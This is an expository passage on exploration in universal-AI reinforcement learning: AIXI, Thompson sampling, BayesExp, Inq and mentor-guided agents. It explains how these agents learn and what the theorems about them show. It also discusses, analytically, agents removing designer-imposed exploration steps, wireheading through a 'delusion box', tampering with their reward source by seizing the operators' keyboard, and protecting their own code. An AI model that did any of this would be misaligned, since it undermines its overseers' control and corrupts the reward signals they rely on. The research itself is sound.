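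Bayes-optimal agents do explore enough in some environments. In a Markov decision process, the next observation and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, if its effective horizon grows without limit and its prior contains only environments of this kind. Exploring such an environment to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps. These steps become a vanishing share of the horizon as it grows, so the agent gives up almost none of its total reward by exploring.

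The result fails with a fixed horizon, even though ergodic environments contain no true traps. If a pit takes 1,000 steps to climb out of and γ = 0.99, the rewards after the climb carry about 0.004% of the total weight, so the pit is practically as bad as a trap. A prior under which every untried action leads to such a pit can stop exploration much as a dogmatic prior does. Under a discounting scheme whose horizon keeps growing, the climb would eventually be negligible.

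### More exploration or a better prior

Leike and Hutter blame these failures on too little exploration, because a discounting agent has to start exploiting while it still relies heavily on its prior. They suggest adding a separate exploration component. Agents that explore this way, or that choose actions by Thompson sampling, have guarantees that AIXI lacks. But Leike and Hutter acknowledge that one such agent must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

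The alternative is to keep the Bayes-optimal agent and give it a better prior, so that it explores as much as it should without being forced. The trap calculation supports this. With p = 0.1, q = 0.1 and 1,000 steps left, a forced trial loses about 10 on average if these probabilities rest on good evidence. If the agent's q of 0.1 is an accident of its programming language and a sound estimate would be 0.01, the same trial gains about 35. An exploration rate set without regard to the prior would be the same in both cases. Limiting forced exploration to an initial learning period does not solve the problem either, because it cannot rule out a trap that opens after the period ends.

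*Musings on Exploration*, an online essay, also opposes forced exploration. An agent that never stops trying every action is certain to fall into a trap eventually if the world contains any. The essay's examples of actions an agent shouldn't try just to learn include launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downward near the ground. It recommends that agents explore as AIXI does, without a separate exploration step.

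A better prior is hard to specify. Leike and Hutter consider the programming languages behind their bad priors unnatural, but they found no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One attempt, from 2010, was to weight universal machines by how easily they simulate one another and find weights that stay stable under this rule, but no such weights exist. Another option is to require short translations in both directions between the chosen language and a reference language, but then someone has to choose the reference language.

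The essay is more optimistic about imaginary traps. An environment with a law of nature that punishes one action takes more bits to describe than one without that law, so a simplicity prior gives it less weight. Most imaginary traps should also conflict with evidence that an agent can obtain safely. For example, physicists could look for signs of the relevant law at lower energies before running a particle accelerator that might destroy the universe. A trap can stop an agent from exploring only if the agent cannot detect it without falling into it.

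A simplicity prior doesn't by itself determine whether an agent should explore, because a hidden high reward also takes extra bits to describe. Suppose an untried action leads to a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever, with equal and small probabilities, and otherwise wastes one step. A very patient agent should then try it only if its present reward is below 0.5. At 0.6, it has more to lose than to gain, even if both outcomes are extremely unlikely. Whether it should explore depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, and a simplicity prior need not make the high reward more likely.

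A commenter on the essay raises two other objections. The first is that a prior over programs includes simple hypotheses that predict well until a critical moment and then change, and the agent cannot foresee the change from earlier evidence. The second is that whether a choice involves a trap depends on how the agent divides up its uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to permanent happiness with probability 70% and to permanent misery otherwise, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. An agent that treats this as one environment with random outcomes simply chooses A. If it treats each combination of outcomes as a separate environment, it faces a trap, although its best choice is still A. The commenter concludes that designers cannot realistically promise an agent that copes with every trap, but can aim for one that acts optimally according to the designers' own considered beliefs.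 That seems a reasonable aim, though it makes the agent's safety depend on how good those beliefs are.

### Removing an imposed exploration step

*Musings on Exploration* also predicts that an agent able to modify itself would remove any exploration step its designers had imposed. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward by the agent's own estimate, so forced departures from it can never raise that expected reward and usually lower it. The agent should remove the step if doing so would lose less expected reward than keeping it.

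A mistaken fear of traps makes this incentive stronger. An agent with p = 0.1 and q = 0.1 and 1,000 steps left expects to lose 10.32 in reward from a forced trial, so it would give up as much as that to prevent the trial. If the trap does not exist, the agent would benefit from being forced. The fully dogmatic robot is an exception. It would expect to be punished for disabling the exploration step, because that would also be a departure from π unless π happened to call for it.

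In another comment on the essay, a reader disputes the prediction, arguing that an agent would keep an exploration step it recognised as useful. This objection matters little for a Bayes-optimal agent, whose plan already includes useful exploration. It matters more for agents that predict their own actions and judge each one by what they expect to happen given that they take it. To calculate that expectation, the agent divides by the probability that it will take the action. If the probability is 1%, the division multiplies an error by a hundred. If it is zero, the expectation is undefined, and arbitrarily bad guesses about the action can persist. An exploration step keeps the probability above zero, so an agent that removed the step might lose its ability to compare its options.

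Forced exploration can mislead such agents too. In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent gets 0.5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 1 for crossing. But if it crosses as an exploration step, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that starts out pessimistic about the bridge crosses only when forced to, sees the bridge explode every time, and never learns that crossing by choice would be safe. The essay calls the problem unfair because the troll specifically punishes experimenting, which is how an agent learns what causes what.

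### Agents that are part of their world

The standard theory separates the agent from its environment, so it cannot represent an agent that edits its own exploration step. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. The prediction about removing exploration therefore extends the theory informally, and no theorem about AIXI establishes it.

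Wyeth and Hutter study a variant called joint AIXI, which uses a single universal distribution to predict both its actions and its observations. As a result, it can't learn everything that ordinary AIXI can. In one simple environment, the reward at each step equals the action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's distribution assigns to the correct rewards falls towards 0 as the history grows, while ordinary AIXI's stays above a fixed positive number. These sequences are not computable, and nobody has shown that joint AIXI would ever choose one. Rescaling the distribution so that its probabilities sum to 1 lets joint AIXI learn every deterministic environment in the class, whatever actions it takes.

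Wyeth and Hutter still hope to obtain on-policy convergence for joint AIXI, a guarantee that ordinary AIXI already has. They favour a different variant, reflective AIXI, which can consider environments containing agents as powerful as itself. Its hypotheses then include its own behaviour, so there is no need to treat its actions as if an adversary had chosen them.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for several agents that learn about one another. Each agent has beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, and it predicts its own actions along with everything else. If its prior gives positive probability to the true universe, its predictions converge to the true probabilities. The agents' behaviour then approaches what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each policy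 is nearly the best response to the agent's own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be false about actions the agent never takes, so an agent could avoid a harmless action forever because it wrongly believes the action leads to disaster.

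## Agents built to explore, and what exploring costs them

A Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring and stay wrong forever about the actions it has given up. Researchers have designed other agents with a separate rule that keeps them exploring for as long as there is something to learn. These agents have long-run guarantees that AIXI lacks. But if the world contains lasting dangers, exploring as much as the guarantees require almost surely destroys or disables the agent.

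### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

The guarantees compare the agent with the best policy available from its current position. Let μ be the true environment, π the agent's policy and h the history before step t. The agent's shortfall at step t is

Δ_t = V*_μ(h) − V^π_μ(h)

where V^π_μ(h) is the value of continuing with π after h, and V*_μ(h) is the highest value that any policy could have after h. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in every one of them and with probability 1,

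Δ_t → 0 as t → ∞

and weakly asymptotically optimal if, under the same conditions,

(Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_n) / n → 0 as n → ∞.

With the two levers that give a reward with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, an agent could pull the worse lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one otherwise. It would then make 11 bad pulls in its first 1,024 steps. Its average shortfall goes to 0, so it meets the weak standard here. It does not meet the strong one, because with γ = 0.9 its shortfall is at least 0.03 at every bad pull, however late the pull happens.

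*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that no agent can meet the strong standard without randomising. The proof starts with an environment where "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. With γ = 0.99, the next 29 steps carry about a quarter of the total weight, so an agent about to choose "down" 29 times in a row has a value of at most 3/8 instead of 1/2. A strongly optimal agent must therefore stop making such runs after some step T. A second environment is the same until T, but after that a run of 29 "downs" makes "down" give a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes the run, so its value stays at 1/2 when about 3/4 is available.

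A randomising agent can escape this argument by letting the probability of starting a run fall towards 0 slowly enough that it still makes infinitely many runs. Its shortfall before each run is then small, because the run was unlikely.

### Why occasional random actions are not enough

Exploring at random with probability 1/t at step t works in bandits because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent never permanently stops exploring. But Cohen and colleagues point out that such an agent can miss features of the environment that appear only rarely. Suppose the household robot's cupboard is unlocked only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The robot explores at step 2^k with probability 2^(−k), and from step 1,024 onwards these probabilities add up to 1/512. If it hasn't opened the cupboard by then, it has less than a 0.2% chance of ever exploring while the door is unlocked.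 Reducing the exploration probability more slowly would solve this case, but if the probability still falls to 0, there are rarer moments that the agent would miss.

Random exploration also works poorly when a discovery takes several unusual actions in a row. If an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, the probability that it explores at both step t and step t + 1 is 1/t × 1/(t + 1). From step 1,000 onwards, these probabilities add up to 1/1,000, so the agent will probably never again explore on two consecutive steps.

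The weakly optimal agent in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* therefore explores in bursts. At step t it starts a burst with probability 1/t and acts at random for about log t steps. The bursts eventually become long enough for any discovery that takes a fixed number of actions, and with infinitely many bursts the agent will find the right sequence by chance. Between bursts, it acts as if it were in the first environment on a fixed list that agrees with everything it has seen. This works in deterministic computable environments under geometric discounting, but fails when the discounting horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. The agent would then have to explore from step t to step 2t repeatedly, and the lost reward would never average out.

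### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for bandit problems, explores by following plans that might be right instead of taking random actions. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extends it to any countable class of environments. The agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then draws again. After the unlucky trial with the two levers, a Thompson sampler would still choose the better lever in one draw out of five, while the Bayes-optimal agent would always choose the worse one.

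Each plan lasts a full horizon because a shorter trial might end before a distant reward arrived. The trials get longer because the agent gradually lowers the share of total discount weight that falls beyond the horizon. With γ = 0.99, lowering that share from 1% to 0.1% lengthens the horizon from 459 steps to 688.

Exploration fades because each trial tests the hypothesis that led to it. If the robot draws a world with an excellent mop in the cupboard, it opens the cupboard, and if there is no mop, it rules that world out. The posterior probability of the true environment never approaches 0, so the agent keeps drawing it and becomes familiar with the best policy. Eventually, almost every environment it draws has an optimal policy that is also nearly optimal in the true one.

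Leike and colleagues prove that the agent's expected shortfall goes to 0, a property they call asymptotic optimality in mean. An agent with this property can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as their probability goes to 0. Cohen and colleagues list the agent as weakly asymptotically optimal, but the 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues leaves that question open, since neither property implies the other.

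Thompson sampling does not meet the strong standard. Suppose staying at home gives a reward of 1/2 per step, and under each of infinitely many hypotheses, a path to a better reward opens after some particular step. The agent cannot rule out a path that opens later, so it keeps drawing such hypotheses and setting out. If no path exists, the agent should turn back after its first step, but it has committed to the plan and takes another. With γ = 0.9, this reduces value by at least 0.045, and it happens infinitely often.

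A Thompson sampler can also explore far more than a Bayes-optimal agent. Suppose there are 101 arms. The first gives a reward of 0.995, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give 0. With γ = 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first arm, so over 100 steps it loses 0.5 compared with always pulling the best arm. The Thompson sampler always draws an environment in which some other arm is best, so it tries about half of the others before finding the right one. Leike and colleagues put its loss at about 50.

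### BayesExp and Inq

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore and Hutter designed and Leike later revised, explores in order to change its beliefs, not to test a promising policy. It measures what it learns by information gain:

IG = Σ_ν w(ν | after) × log₂ [w(ν | after) / w(ν | before)]

where w(ν | before) and w(ν | after) are the probabilities of environment ν before and after the new observations. For the unlucky trial that lowered one probability from 1/2 to 1/5, the gain is about 0.28 bits. The agent cannot predict which way its beliefs will move, since it would then have moved them already, but it can calculate how far it expects them to move. With even odds on the two levers, one pull has an expected gain of about 0.08 bits.

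When the expected gain from exploring exceeds a threshold, BayesExp stops pursuing reward and follows the most informative plan for a burst of steps. Otherwise it acts Bayes-optimally. The threshold falls over time and the bursts lengthen, at a rate that depends on the discounting.

Exploration still becomes rarer because there is only a limited amount to learn. The agent expects to gain no more information over its whole life than the entropy of its prior, which measures its initial uncertainty. For the two levers, this is 1 bit, so it would expect at most 20 bursts worth 0.05 bits or more each. Between bursts, its beliefs about the effects of every sequence of actions are nearly accurate. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

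A Thompson sampler follows only policies that would be optimal in some environment it considers possible, so it may never learn what other policies would do. BayesExp learns about those policies too, even when the information has no bearing on reward. For example, a household robot built this way would read the books it was supposed to dust, even if their contents didn't affect its reward.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, presented the first agent to meet the strong standard in all computable environments, including those with random outcomes. They named it Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Like BayesExp, it explores to gain information, but it never commits to a burst of exploration.

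Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m. An expedition is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain from the point where it starts. At each step, Inq can take the action prescribed by an expedition starting now or by one that could have started up to m − 1 steps ago. For each such expedition, the probability of taking its action is

ρ = min { 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain }

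where η is a constant that the designer chooses. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action. There are m possible starting points for each m, so the upper limits add up to 1/(1×2) + 1/(2×3) + 1/(3×4) + … = 1, and the total probability of exploring never exceeds 1.

Inq completes an expedition only if it chooses it again at every step. A three-step expedition has a probability of at most 1/36 per step, so the chance of choosing it three times running is at most 1 in 46,656. Exploring this way is slow, but if an agent always completed its long expeditions, its value would drop sharply every time it began one. Inq's value stays close to that of the Bayes-optimal action as long as its total probability of exploring is small.

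That probability goes to 0 because the information is limited. Suppose ρ stayed above some positive number c at infinitely many steps, for some length m. Each time, Inq would have a chance of at least c^m of completing the expedition, with an expected gain of at least c/η, so its expected information gain over its life would be infinite. But its prior has finite entropy, which makes this impossible. To ensure the entropy is finite, Cohen and colleagues use the weights 2^(−(1+ε)K), rescaled to sum to 1, with ε slightly above 0, instead of 2^(−K). The expected gain from even the most informative expedition must therefore go to 0. As it does, Inq becomes able to accurately predict the results of any plan of any fixed length, including the best one.

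The proof requires a bounded horizon, which geometric discounting provides. If the horizon kept growing, it might extend beyond what Inq had learned about the distant future, and Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent could then meet the strong standard. Inq is not computable, though versions for smaller classes of environments are.

An approximate version of Inq ran in the AIXIjs software on grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. One cell in each grid dispensed a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent entered it. The agents planned six steps ahead with γ = 0.99, using 600 simulated futures per decision, and results were averaged over 50 runs. On the small grid, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally well. On the large one, Inq matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling. The likely reason is that a Thompson sampler often draws a world whose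 dispenser is more than six steps away. None of its plans then reach a reward, so it moves at random, while the other two agents always have a reason to visit new cells. The grids contained no traps, so the runs measured how quickly the agents explored but not the risks of exploring.

### Agents that value only information

BayesExp and Inq take their method of exploring from the knowledge-seeking agent, which ignores reward. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* defines one version. Its utility, measured a fixed number of steps ahead, is minus the total prior weight of the environments still consistent with its history. It therefore seeks observations that rule out as many environments as possible.

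They compared this agent with a reward-seeking one, giving both access to a "delusion box". The box sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to replace any observation, including the reward, with another. The household robot would have such a box if it could overwrite the scores it receives from the phone.

Let P be the reward-seeker's probability that the box exists, and r its expected reward without using it. Using the box has a value of at least P, because the box, if it exists, gives a reward of 1 at every step. Not using it has a value of at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward of 1 if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is 2/3 for r = 0.5 and about 0.91 for r = 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for P to be as high as necessary. They do not address whether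 it would give up any reward to find the box.

The knowledge-seeker gains little from the box because it determines what the box shows, so those observations reveal nothing about the world behind it. Trying the box briefly could be informative, but an agent that relied on it could not rule out any more environments. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker with full knowledge of its environment will not use the box consistently, and they expect the same of one that is still learning. They argue for both conclusions but do not state them as theorems.

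They then allow the environment to rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because the box gives it maximal reward for as long as it survives. The knowledge-seeker must also protect its code, but it gains no information just by surviving, so it continues to investigate the world. Ring and Orseau suggest that the knowledge-seeker may be the most suitable design for general AI. It avoids deceiving itself, but because it values only information, it has no reason to do useful tasks such as cleaning the flat.

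### Why enough exploration destroys the agent

In their 2020 paper on curiosity, Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. The proof relies on a "No Heaven" assumption that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not at almost every step within its horizon.

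An event is accessible if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. More exactly, some situation that a program can recognise occurs infinitely often, and following some computable policy for k time steps from there causes the event with a probability above some fixed ε > 0. For example, a household robot's destruction is accessible if the robot keeps arriving at the top of the stairs, where rolling forward for three time steps would wreck it one time in ten.

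The proof first shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose the robot only ever rolled towards the stairs five times, and consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until a sixth attempt, after which every reward is 1. This environment is computable, so the guarantee has to hold there too. The robot never makes the sixth attempt, so its history and behavior are the same in both environments. In the second environment, it could have a value of 1 each time it is about to complete an attempt, but by the No Heaven assumption its actual value stays below 1 by a margin that does not vanish. That contradicts strong asymptotic optimality, so there can't be a last attempt.

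Each attempt has a probability of at least ε of causing the event, so the probability that it has not happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.1, this bound is about 0.5% after 50 attempts and 0.003% after 100. It goes to 0 as the attempts continue, so the robot is eventually destroyed unless the opportunities stop.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had that ability. But a person or an autopilot would have to lose a great deal of ordinary capacity before self-destruction became impossible. They note that psychiatric hospitals treat even a pen as a possible means of self-harm. A robot with broken wheels is incapacitated in this sense. So is a robot behind a permanent stair gate, if the stairs were its only danger, though it has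 lost much less capacity.

Similarly, for a weakly optimal agent, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities for it no longer make up a lasting share of the agent's time. Such an agent could avoid staircases forever if it came across them less and less often.

The theorem also applies to the robot sending itself a score from the phone. A strongly optimal robot must eventually do this or lose the opportunity. If it could keep the phone forever and give itself perfect scores, the No Heaven assumption would be false. But according to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even without that assumption. These agents would therefore experiment with the source of their reward, just as they would with the stairs.

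The paper also tested all three agents on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Under every agent's prior, an unseen cell was as likely to hold a trap as a reward dispenser. All three still explored until they fell into traps, and an agent that left exploring to a mentor outperformed them. Inq decides whether to explore based on how much it would learn, ignoring how much reward it might lose. A Thompson sampler avoids the traps in the world it has sampled, but the real traps may be in other cells.

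### Why a trapped agent still counts as optimal

Asymptotic optimality does not penalise an agent for falling into a trap, because V* is the best value available from the agent's current position. A robot lying broken at the foot of the stairs gets a reward of 0, but no policy could get more from there, so its shortfall is 0. An agent that destroys itself at the first step is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore the traps, since they might contain hidden treasure.

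Regret would include the damage, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the start. But Kosoy's example of two environments with the actions swapped showed that no agent can keep its regret low in both. In environment A, action 1 is the trap and action 2 gives a reward of 1 forever. In environment B, the reverse holds. The agent's first choice can't depend on which environment it is in. If it takes action 1 with probability p, its probability of being trapped is p in A and 1 − p in B. These add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin makes both exactly 1/2, and even a more intelligent agent can't improve on this worst case.

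If we add a charger where the agent can stay for a guaranteed reward of 0.6 per step, a Bayes-optimal agent that considers A and B equally likely stays there, because it expects an average of only 0.5 from either risky action. An asymptotically optimal agent cannot stay there forever, because a value of 1 remains available from the charger in both environments and its shortfall would remain at 0.4. It must eventually take a risky action. Its shortfall is then 0 whether it wins or loses, so it meets the standard, but its expected reward is lower than if it had stayed at the charger.

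### Bayes-optimality instead

Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayes-optimal agent that explores at first and later stops. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that this change will never happen and 1/4 that it has already happened. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, trying action 1 immediately has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is at least 99% sure that the change will never happen. Another attempt would then have an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues call AIXI's decision to stop exploring reasonable, given their theorem.

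Cohen presented the paper in an online post, *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*. One commenter doubted that the guarantee was worth having, because it covers universes whose laws of physics change tomorrow, and people can do well without preparing for those. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty force the same choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. A draft review for the *Alignment Newsletter*, posted in the same discussion, suggested that an agent with a good model of the world can explore where it is unsure of the reward but confident that nothing will go permanently wrong, as people do when they try a new food.

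Wei Dai, another commenter, asked why the paper recommended more theory about "parenting" agents when its results seemed to support replacing asymptotic optimality with Bayes-optimality. Cohen answered that the simplest form of parenting already assumes a Bayes-optimal agent. How much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior, as the dogmatic prior shows. He agreed that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but saw no assurance that the balance would be right. If trusted "parents" can steer the agent towards situations where learning is less dangerous, he saw no reason not to use them.

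Dai's question also limits what the destruction theorem implies about advanced AI. The theorem applies only to agents that explore enough to be asymptotically optimal, and an agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to seek asymptotic optimality for its own sake.

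## Agents that leave exploration to a mentor

A household robot can learn about the stairs without experimenting on them if someone who knows them controls the robot for a while. Researchers call this helper a mentor, a human or trusted policy that can choose actions for the agent. The agent sees what follows the mentor's actions, so it can learn things that it might otherwise have to risk destruction to find out.

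### Planning for the worst plausible world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) aim for an agent that avoids failures nobody has described to it. Designers could forbid all bad outcomes if they could define them, but in a complex environment they can't.

Like AIXI, their agent has a prior over many world-models, each a possible environment, and updates it by Bayes' rule. But it does not average over all of them. It ranks the models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a fixed number β between 0 and 1. Call the result the β-set. The agent then follows the policy

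π_β = argmax_π min_{ν in β-set} V^π_ν(h)

where V^π_ν(h) is the value of policy π in model ν after history h. In other words, it finds each policy's lowest value across the β-set, which Cohen and Hutter call its pessimistic value, and picks the policy for which this is highest.

Suppose there are three models, and the agent can choose between a new action and a familiar one:

| Model | Posterior | Reward from new action | Reward from familiar action |
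|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximises expected reward takes the new action, because its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.69. A pessimist with β = 0.8 has to consider both models A and B, because it needs their combined weight to exceed 0.8. The worst case for the new action is then 0.2, so the agent declines. With β = 0.5, model A is enough, and the agent accepts.

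A long future can justify a trial with a poor immediate return for a Bayes-optimal agent, but it doesn't change the pessimist's choice in this example. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a single trial would reveal the true model. Trying the new action once, and going back if the reward is 0.2, has a value of 0.9 in models A and C and 0.497 in model B. The average is about 0.78, far above the 0.5 from never trying. The pessimist with β = 0.8 still declines because it compares 0.497 with 0.5, so it gives up a 70% chance of an extra 0.4 at every step to avoid a possible one-time loss of 0.3.

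Cohen and Hutter adapted this rule from an optimistic agent that plans for the best case in order to explore. They cite a 2003 experiment by Chris Gaskett in which planning for the very worst outcome did more harm than good. Their agent is less extreme because β lets it ignore the least probable models.

### When the pessimistic agent defers

A pessimist left to itself might never learn anything about the new action, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. The agent has a second posterior, over policies the mentor might be following, which it updates only on actions the mentor has chosen. At every step it draws one mentor policy and one world-model at random from the two posteriors. Let X be the value of that policy in that world, and Y the highest pessimistic value the agent can achieve by itself. The agent also draws a positive random number Z, for example one spread evenly between 0 and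 2. It defers to the mentor if

X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

So it is most likely to ask when the mentor might be able to earn much more than the agent can safely count on.

Suppose the pessimist with β = 0.8 considers it equally likely that the mentor always takes the new action and that the mentor always takes the familiar one. Y is then 0.5. X exceeds Y only if the agent draws the mentor policy that takes the new action (probability 0.5) and either model A or model C (probability 0.7). In that case X is 0.9, so the agent defers only if Z is below 0.4 (probability 0.2). The agent therefore defers with probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.07.

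If the mentor takes the new action and it yields a reward of 0.9, this shows that model B is false, and the agent takes the action itself from then on. If the mentor takes the familiar action, the agent concludes that the mentor never takes the new one and stops deferring. Nobody then tries the new action, even if it would have yielded 0.9 forever.

### What the agent achieves

Cohen and Hutter prove two results about performance. With probability 1,

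lim inf (value of π_β − value of the mentor's policy) ≥ 0

as the number of steps grows, and the probability of deferring goes to 0. The agent therefore ends up doing at least about as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. The theorems assume geometric discounting and a prior that gives positive probability to both the true environment and the mentor's actual policy. They also assume that actual rewards never fall below some fixed positive number, which ensures that Y is 0 only finitely often. The mentor need not be any good.

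The proof uses the fact that all the models in the β-set eventually predict what the agent will see almost exactly as the true environment does. Suppose the mentor's policy remained better than the agent's by some fixed margin at infinitely many steps. The agent would keep sampling the true environment and the mentor's true policy, so it would keep deferring, sometimes for many steps in a row, and would learn from these runs how much reward the mentor's policy earns. The mentor's policy would then have a higher pessimistic value than the agent's own, which is impossible because the agent always picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

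As with asymptotic optimality, both values in the theorem are calculated from the agent's current position, so an agent caught in a trap can still meet the standard. Plaut and colleagues criticise several guarantees for agents with mentors for this reason.

The theorem about deferring doesn't limit the total number of times the agent defers to the mentor. If the probability of deferring at step t were 1/√t, it would go to 0, but the agent would still defer about 2,000 times in its first million steps. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred a bound on how long learning takes, but they know of none for environments this general, except bounds on errors in predicting the results of the agent's own policy.

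### Respecting precedent

The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be any event that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action, within certain limits on time and memory. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be a copy of it that behaves identically until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The agent's models must include every environment that a program can simulate within similar limits, so they include μ_E. According to the theorem, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

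1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the prior probability of the copy. The mentor may still cause E. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

The copy is the kind of environment that makes a dogmatic prior harmful, but here it protects the agent. As with the dogmatic prior, no experience before E happens can change the relative probability of μ and μ_E. Models outside the β-set have a combined probability below 1 − β, so any model with a posterior of at least 1 − β must be in the set. If μ_E is in the set, every policy that would cause E has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent therefore does something else, or defers to the mentor if every policy has a pessimistic value of 0. In the earlier example, the dogmatic prior had to give the trap a probability of 10/11 to stop AIXI, but a probability of 1% is enough to stop a pessimist with β = 0.99.

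The rest of the proof limits the chance that the posterior of μ_E ever falls too low. For any c above 1, the probability that the true environment's posterior ever drops to 1/c of its prior is at most 1/c. Until E happens, the posterior of μ_E falls in the same proportion as the true environment's.

The required β can be very high. Suppose the true environment has a prior probability of 0.01 and the copy a tenth of that. To be 99% sure that the agent never causes E, the designers need β = 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If that raised the true environment's probability to 0.5, β = 0.9995 would be enough. The theorem also covers each event separately, so a fixed β gives little or no protection against an event so complicated that its copy has a negligible prior.

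The probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take therefore approaches 1 as β does, provided that a program can recognise such actions within the limits. But an observer can still tell the agent from the mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives 1/2. However high β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer who tests for a slight bias towards heads will therefore eventually be 99% sure of one, but would probably never have become that sure by watching the mentor alone.

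This example also shows a gap in the precedent theorem. When β is close to 1, the agent probably doesn't make the final choice that convinces the observer. But the observer is certain to be convinced, so the mentor probably makes that choice, after the agent has brought the count close to the number needed. Similarly, a mentor that would almost never cause a harmful event on its own might cause one from a situation the agent has created.

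Cohen and Hutter also consider an agent that is unsure whether its reward depends on the operators' satisfaction or on the number entered at a keyboard. A Bayes-optimal agent would benefit from taking over the keyboard as an experiment. A pessimist whose β-set includes both possibilities assigns this experiment a low value, because it would leave the operators dissatisfied. They offer this example only as an informal motivation for pessimism, but it suggests that a highly capable agent could still decline to investigate the source of its reward.

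### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues designed another agent, Mentee, in their paper on curiosity. When Mentee acts alone it is Bayes-optimal, so in the three-model example it would take the new action. It decides when to defer by how much it expects to learn. For every length m, it estimates the information gain from m steps under the mentor's control, counting what it would learn about both the environment and the mentor's policy. It defers with probability

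Σ_m Σ_k 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min { 1, (η/m) × IG_{m,k} }

where η is a constant, k runs from 0 to m − 1, and IG_{m,k} is the expected information gain from m steps of mentoring that could have started k steps ago. The formula closely resembles Inq's. But Inq explores with whatever plan is most informative, while Mentee can only learn in this way from what the mentor chooses to do.

Like Inq, Mentee has only a limited amount to learn, so its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to 0. If its effective horizon is bounded, its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. The pessimistic agent has the same two guarantees, as well as the precedent theorem, which has no counterpart for Mentee.

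Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on the 10 × 10 grid of traps where Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling had explored until they were trapped. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the three other agents and more than its mentor. It deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. It was inefficient mainly because the mentor sometimes led it away from a reward dispenser and Mentee was slow to return.

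The experiment gave Mentee a simple mentor. Mentee's prior correctly assumed that the mentor chose at random from some set of directions in each cell. A human mentor would be much harder to model.

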